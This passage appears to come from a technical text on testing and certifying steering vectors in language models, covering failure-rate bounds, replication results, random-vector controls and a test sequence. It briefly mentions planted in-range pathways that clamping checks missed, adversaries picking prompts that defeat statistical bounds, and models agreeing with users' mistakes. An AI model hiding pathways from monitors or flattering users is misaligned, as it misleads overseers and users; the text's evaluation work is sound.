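Neither bound applies to prompts from a different distribution. A map could fail on every question about drug doses and still satisfy the 0.1% bound if such questions make up 0.05% of the test distribution. In a medical application, its failure rate could be far higher. The failure rate can rise at most tenfold if no prompt becomes more than ten times as likely, but we rarely know whether this condition holds. An adversary can choose prompts that all fail, so the bound offers no protection against attacks.

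Raj (2026) did something close to this kind of certification in *How Far Can You Steer?*. Raj steered seven behaviours, in both directions, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each case, Raj chose the strongest effect that kept the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy within a set limit on three benchmarks, then fixed the steering vector, layer and strength and repeated the tests on new questions.

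| Allowed loss of accuracy | Settings with any steering | Settings that passed again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 |

To pass again, a setting also had to keep its intended effect. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings did, and most of the failures came from the accuracy tests.

Raj notes that wide confidence intervals may explain some of these failures. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 10% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses on average. The measured change in accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so its 95% lower bound would average about 1.3 points below zero. The map would usually fail a 1-point limit, even though it doesn't reduce accuracy on average. It would also have a large off-target effect on individual answers, which the accuracy figure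 wouldn't show.

The certificates didn't extend to other abilities. The settings chosen under the 3-point limit lowered accuracy on 64 mathematics problems by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Multiple-choice results carried over unevenly to free text. Vectors meant to increase hallucination and vectors meant to decrease it both raised it slightly, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.

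### Checks on the later layers

Layer-by-layer matching and clamping can detect problems that don't yet affect the answer. On their own, they certify only that some internal quantity looked normal on the prompts tested. For example, clamping often missed the in-range pathways that Liu and Chen planted.

These checks can be part of a statistical certificate. Suppose we count a prompt as a failure if any later neuron leaves its normal range. If we test 3,000 random prompts and see no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of such prompts would fail. The statistics are the same as before, but the certificate now covers an internal quantity and not just the output. It still doesn't imply that the output is right, or that the later layers used the intended mechanism.

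### Why matching outputs don't identify the mechanism

Edits can produce the same output in different ways. In the first toy example, adding (6, 0) or (20, −20) gave the same score, so no test of that score could distinguish the two edits, even though the larger one relied on a silent unit.

Because many vectors can have the same first-order effect, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that successful steering doesn't show that a vector is the model's own direction for a concept such as politeness. They also describe an exact equivalence. If we change a layer's coordinates with an invertible matrix and adjust the next layer's weights to match, applying the same matrix to the steering vector leaves the steered outputs unchanged, even though the vector may then point in a very different direction. This requires changing the weights, so the equivalence is between two models rather than two edits to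 one model.

In their experiments, edits with similar trait scores can still differ greatly in how they change the output. In an appendix, they added a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector and measured how far the next-token logits moved. The extra vector moved the logits 54–105% as far as steering itself had.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further than adding a perpendicular vector to it. But in a space with many dimensions, the replacement is also a larger change, about 1.41 times as long as the added vector. If every direction had the same effect, adding the perpendicular vector would therefore move the logits about 71% as far as the replacement. The measured figures were 67–73% in Qwen and 47–68% in Llama, so only the Llama results give much evidence that the perpendicular directions matter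 less.

The general argument doesn't depend on these measurements. The mechanism doesn't matter to a certificate that covers only outputs on a stated set of inputs, but it does matter if we want to extend the result to untested inputs, because two mechanisms that produce the same outputs on the test prompts may produce different ones elsewhere.

Behavioural tests can rule out some mechanisms if they include cases where those mechanisms predict different answers. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested vectors meant to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, using pairs of prompts with the user wrong in one and right in the other. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering favoured the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right. The vector seems to have made the model contradict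 the user whether or not the user was right. All four combinations would have passed the usual test, which includes only mistaken users.

They also compared steering with random vectors, after scaling each vector to change the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. In Qwen3-14B, random vectors still had 26.5% of the steering vector's effect on average, and vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the steering vector had 73%. Beating random vectors is therefore weak evidence that a particular direction is special. Raj used a similar control across 109 settings and found that random vectors had almost no average effect, so the Qwen3-14B result may not be typical.

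### A test sequence for one steering matrix

For a particular W and b, it makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work and save the held-out prompts for last. Each step below can refute a different claim.

1. Compute (W − I)h + b at every token position on inputs that should be unaffected. A nonzero edit refutes the claim that the map leaves them exactly alone. Also check the largest singular value of W − I, because a high value means that a state far from the fitting data could receive a very large edit.
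2. Run the model with and without the map on the same fixed text, and compare the output probabilities. Use forecasts to decide which behaviours to examine first, but include ones with no forecast effect. A change above the tolerance refutes the claim for that behaviour.
3. Test paired prompts on which the intended mechanism and a simpler one predict different answers, such as a user who is right and one who is wrong. The wrong pattern of answers refutes the proposed mechanism.
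4. Replace each edit with Q[(W − I)h + b], where Q is a random rotation, and adjust its strength as in *SteerCheck*. This keeps the relative sizes of the edits but changes their directions. If the behaviour changes just as much, the direction W was fitted to find isn't responsible.
5. Compare the updates from later blocks, and clamp later neurons to their normal ranges. If clamping removes the intended effect, this counts against the claim that the map works through ordinary activity, although self-repair can complicate the result.
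6. Fix the map and run it once on held-out prompts, with full written responses as well as multiple-choice questions. Too many failures refute the claimed failure rate.
7. Test other languages, long conversations and prompts that people have designed to cause failures. A single failure refutes the claim that the behaviour never changes on such inputs, but passing doesn't prove it.

A map that passes the first five steps can still fail the sixth, because those steps cover only the prompts and mechanisms that someone thought to examine.

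The held-out test loses its value if we keep changing the map until one passes. Suppose we try 20 maps, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and test each on 3,000 new prompts. The chance that at least one passes without a failure is about 64%. If we reuse the same prompts, we may also fit the map to them. After a failure, we should use new prompts and either report the earlier attempts or require higher confidence.

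### When bounded evidence is enough

For most uses of steering, it is unreasonable to require proof that the model works as intended on every possible prompt. We have no such proof for the unsteered model, and changing the prompt or fine-tuning the weights can have side effects too. It is more practical to judge whether the risk steering adds is acceptable compared with the alternatives.

Suppose a company steers an assistant towards shorter answers, and when the steering fails, an answer leaves out a useful detail. With 10,000 requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means at most 10 bad answers a day on average. The company can check random samples of real conversations, which keeps the evidence up to date as users' requests change. If failures become too common, it can turn the steering off without retraining the model.

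The same rate could be unacceptable if one failure might help someone build a weapon. An attacker can try thousands of prompts and needs only one to work, so evidence from random prompts is of little use. A stronger case for steering in such cases would combine adversarial testing with safeguards outside the model, so that safety doesn't depend on the map alone. An exact switch would also help by keeping the original behaviour wherever steering isn't needed, but it wouldn't make the steered responses safer.
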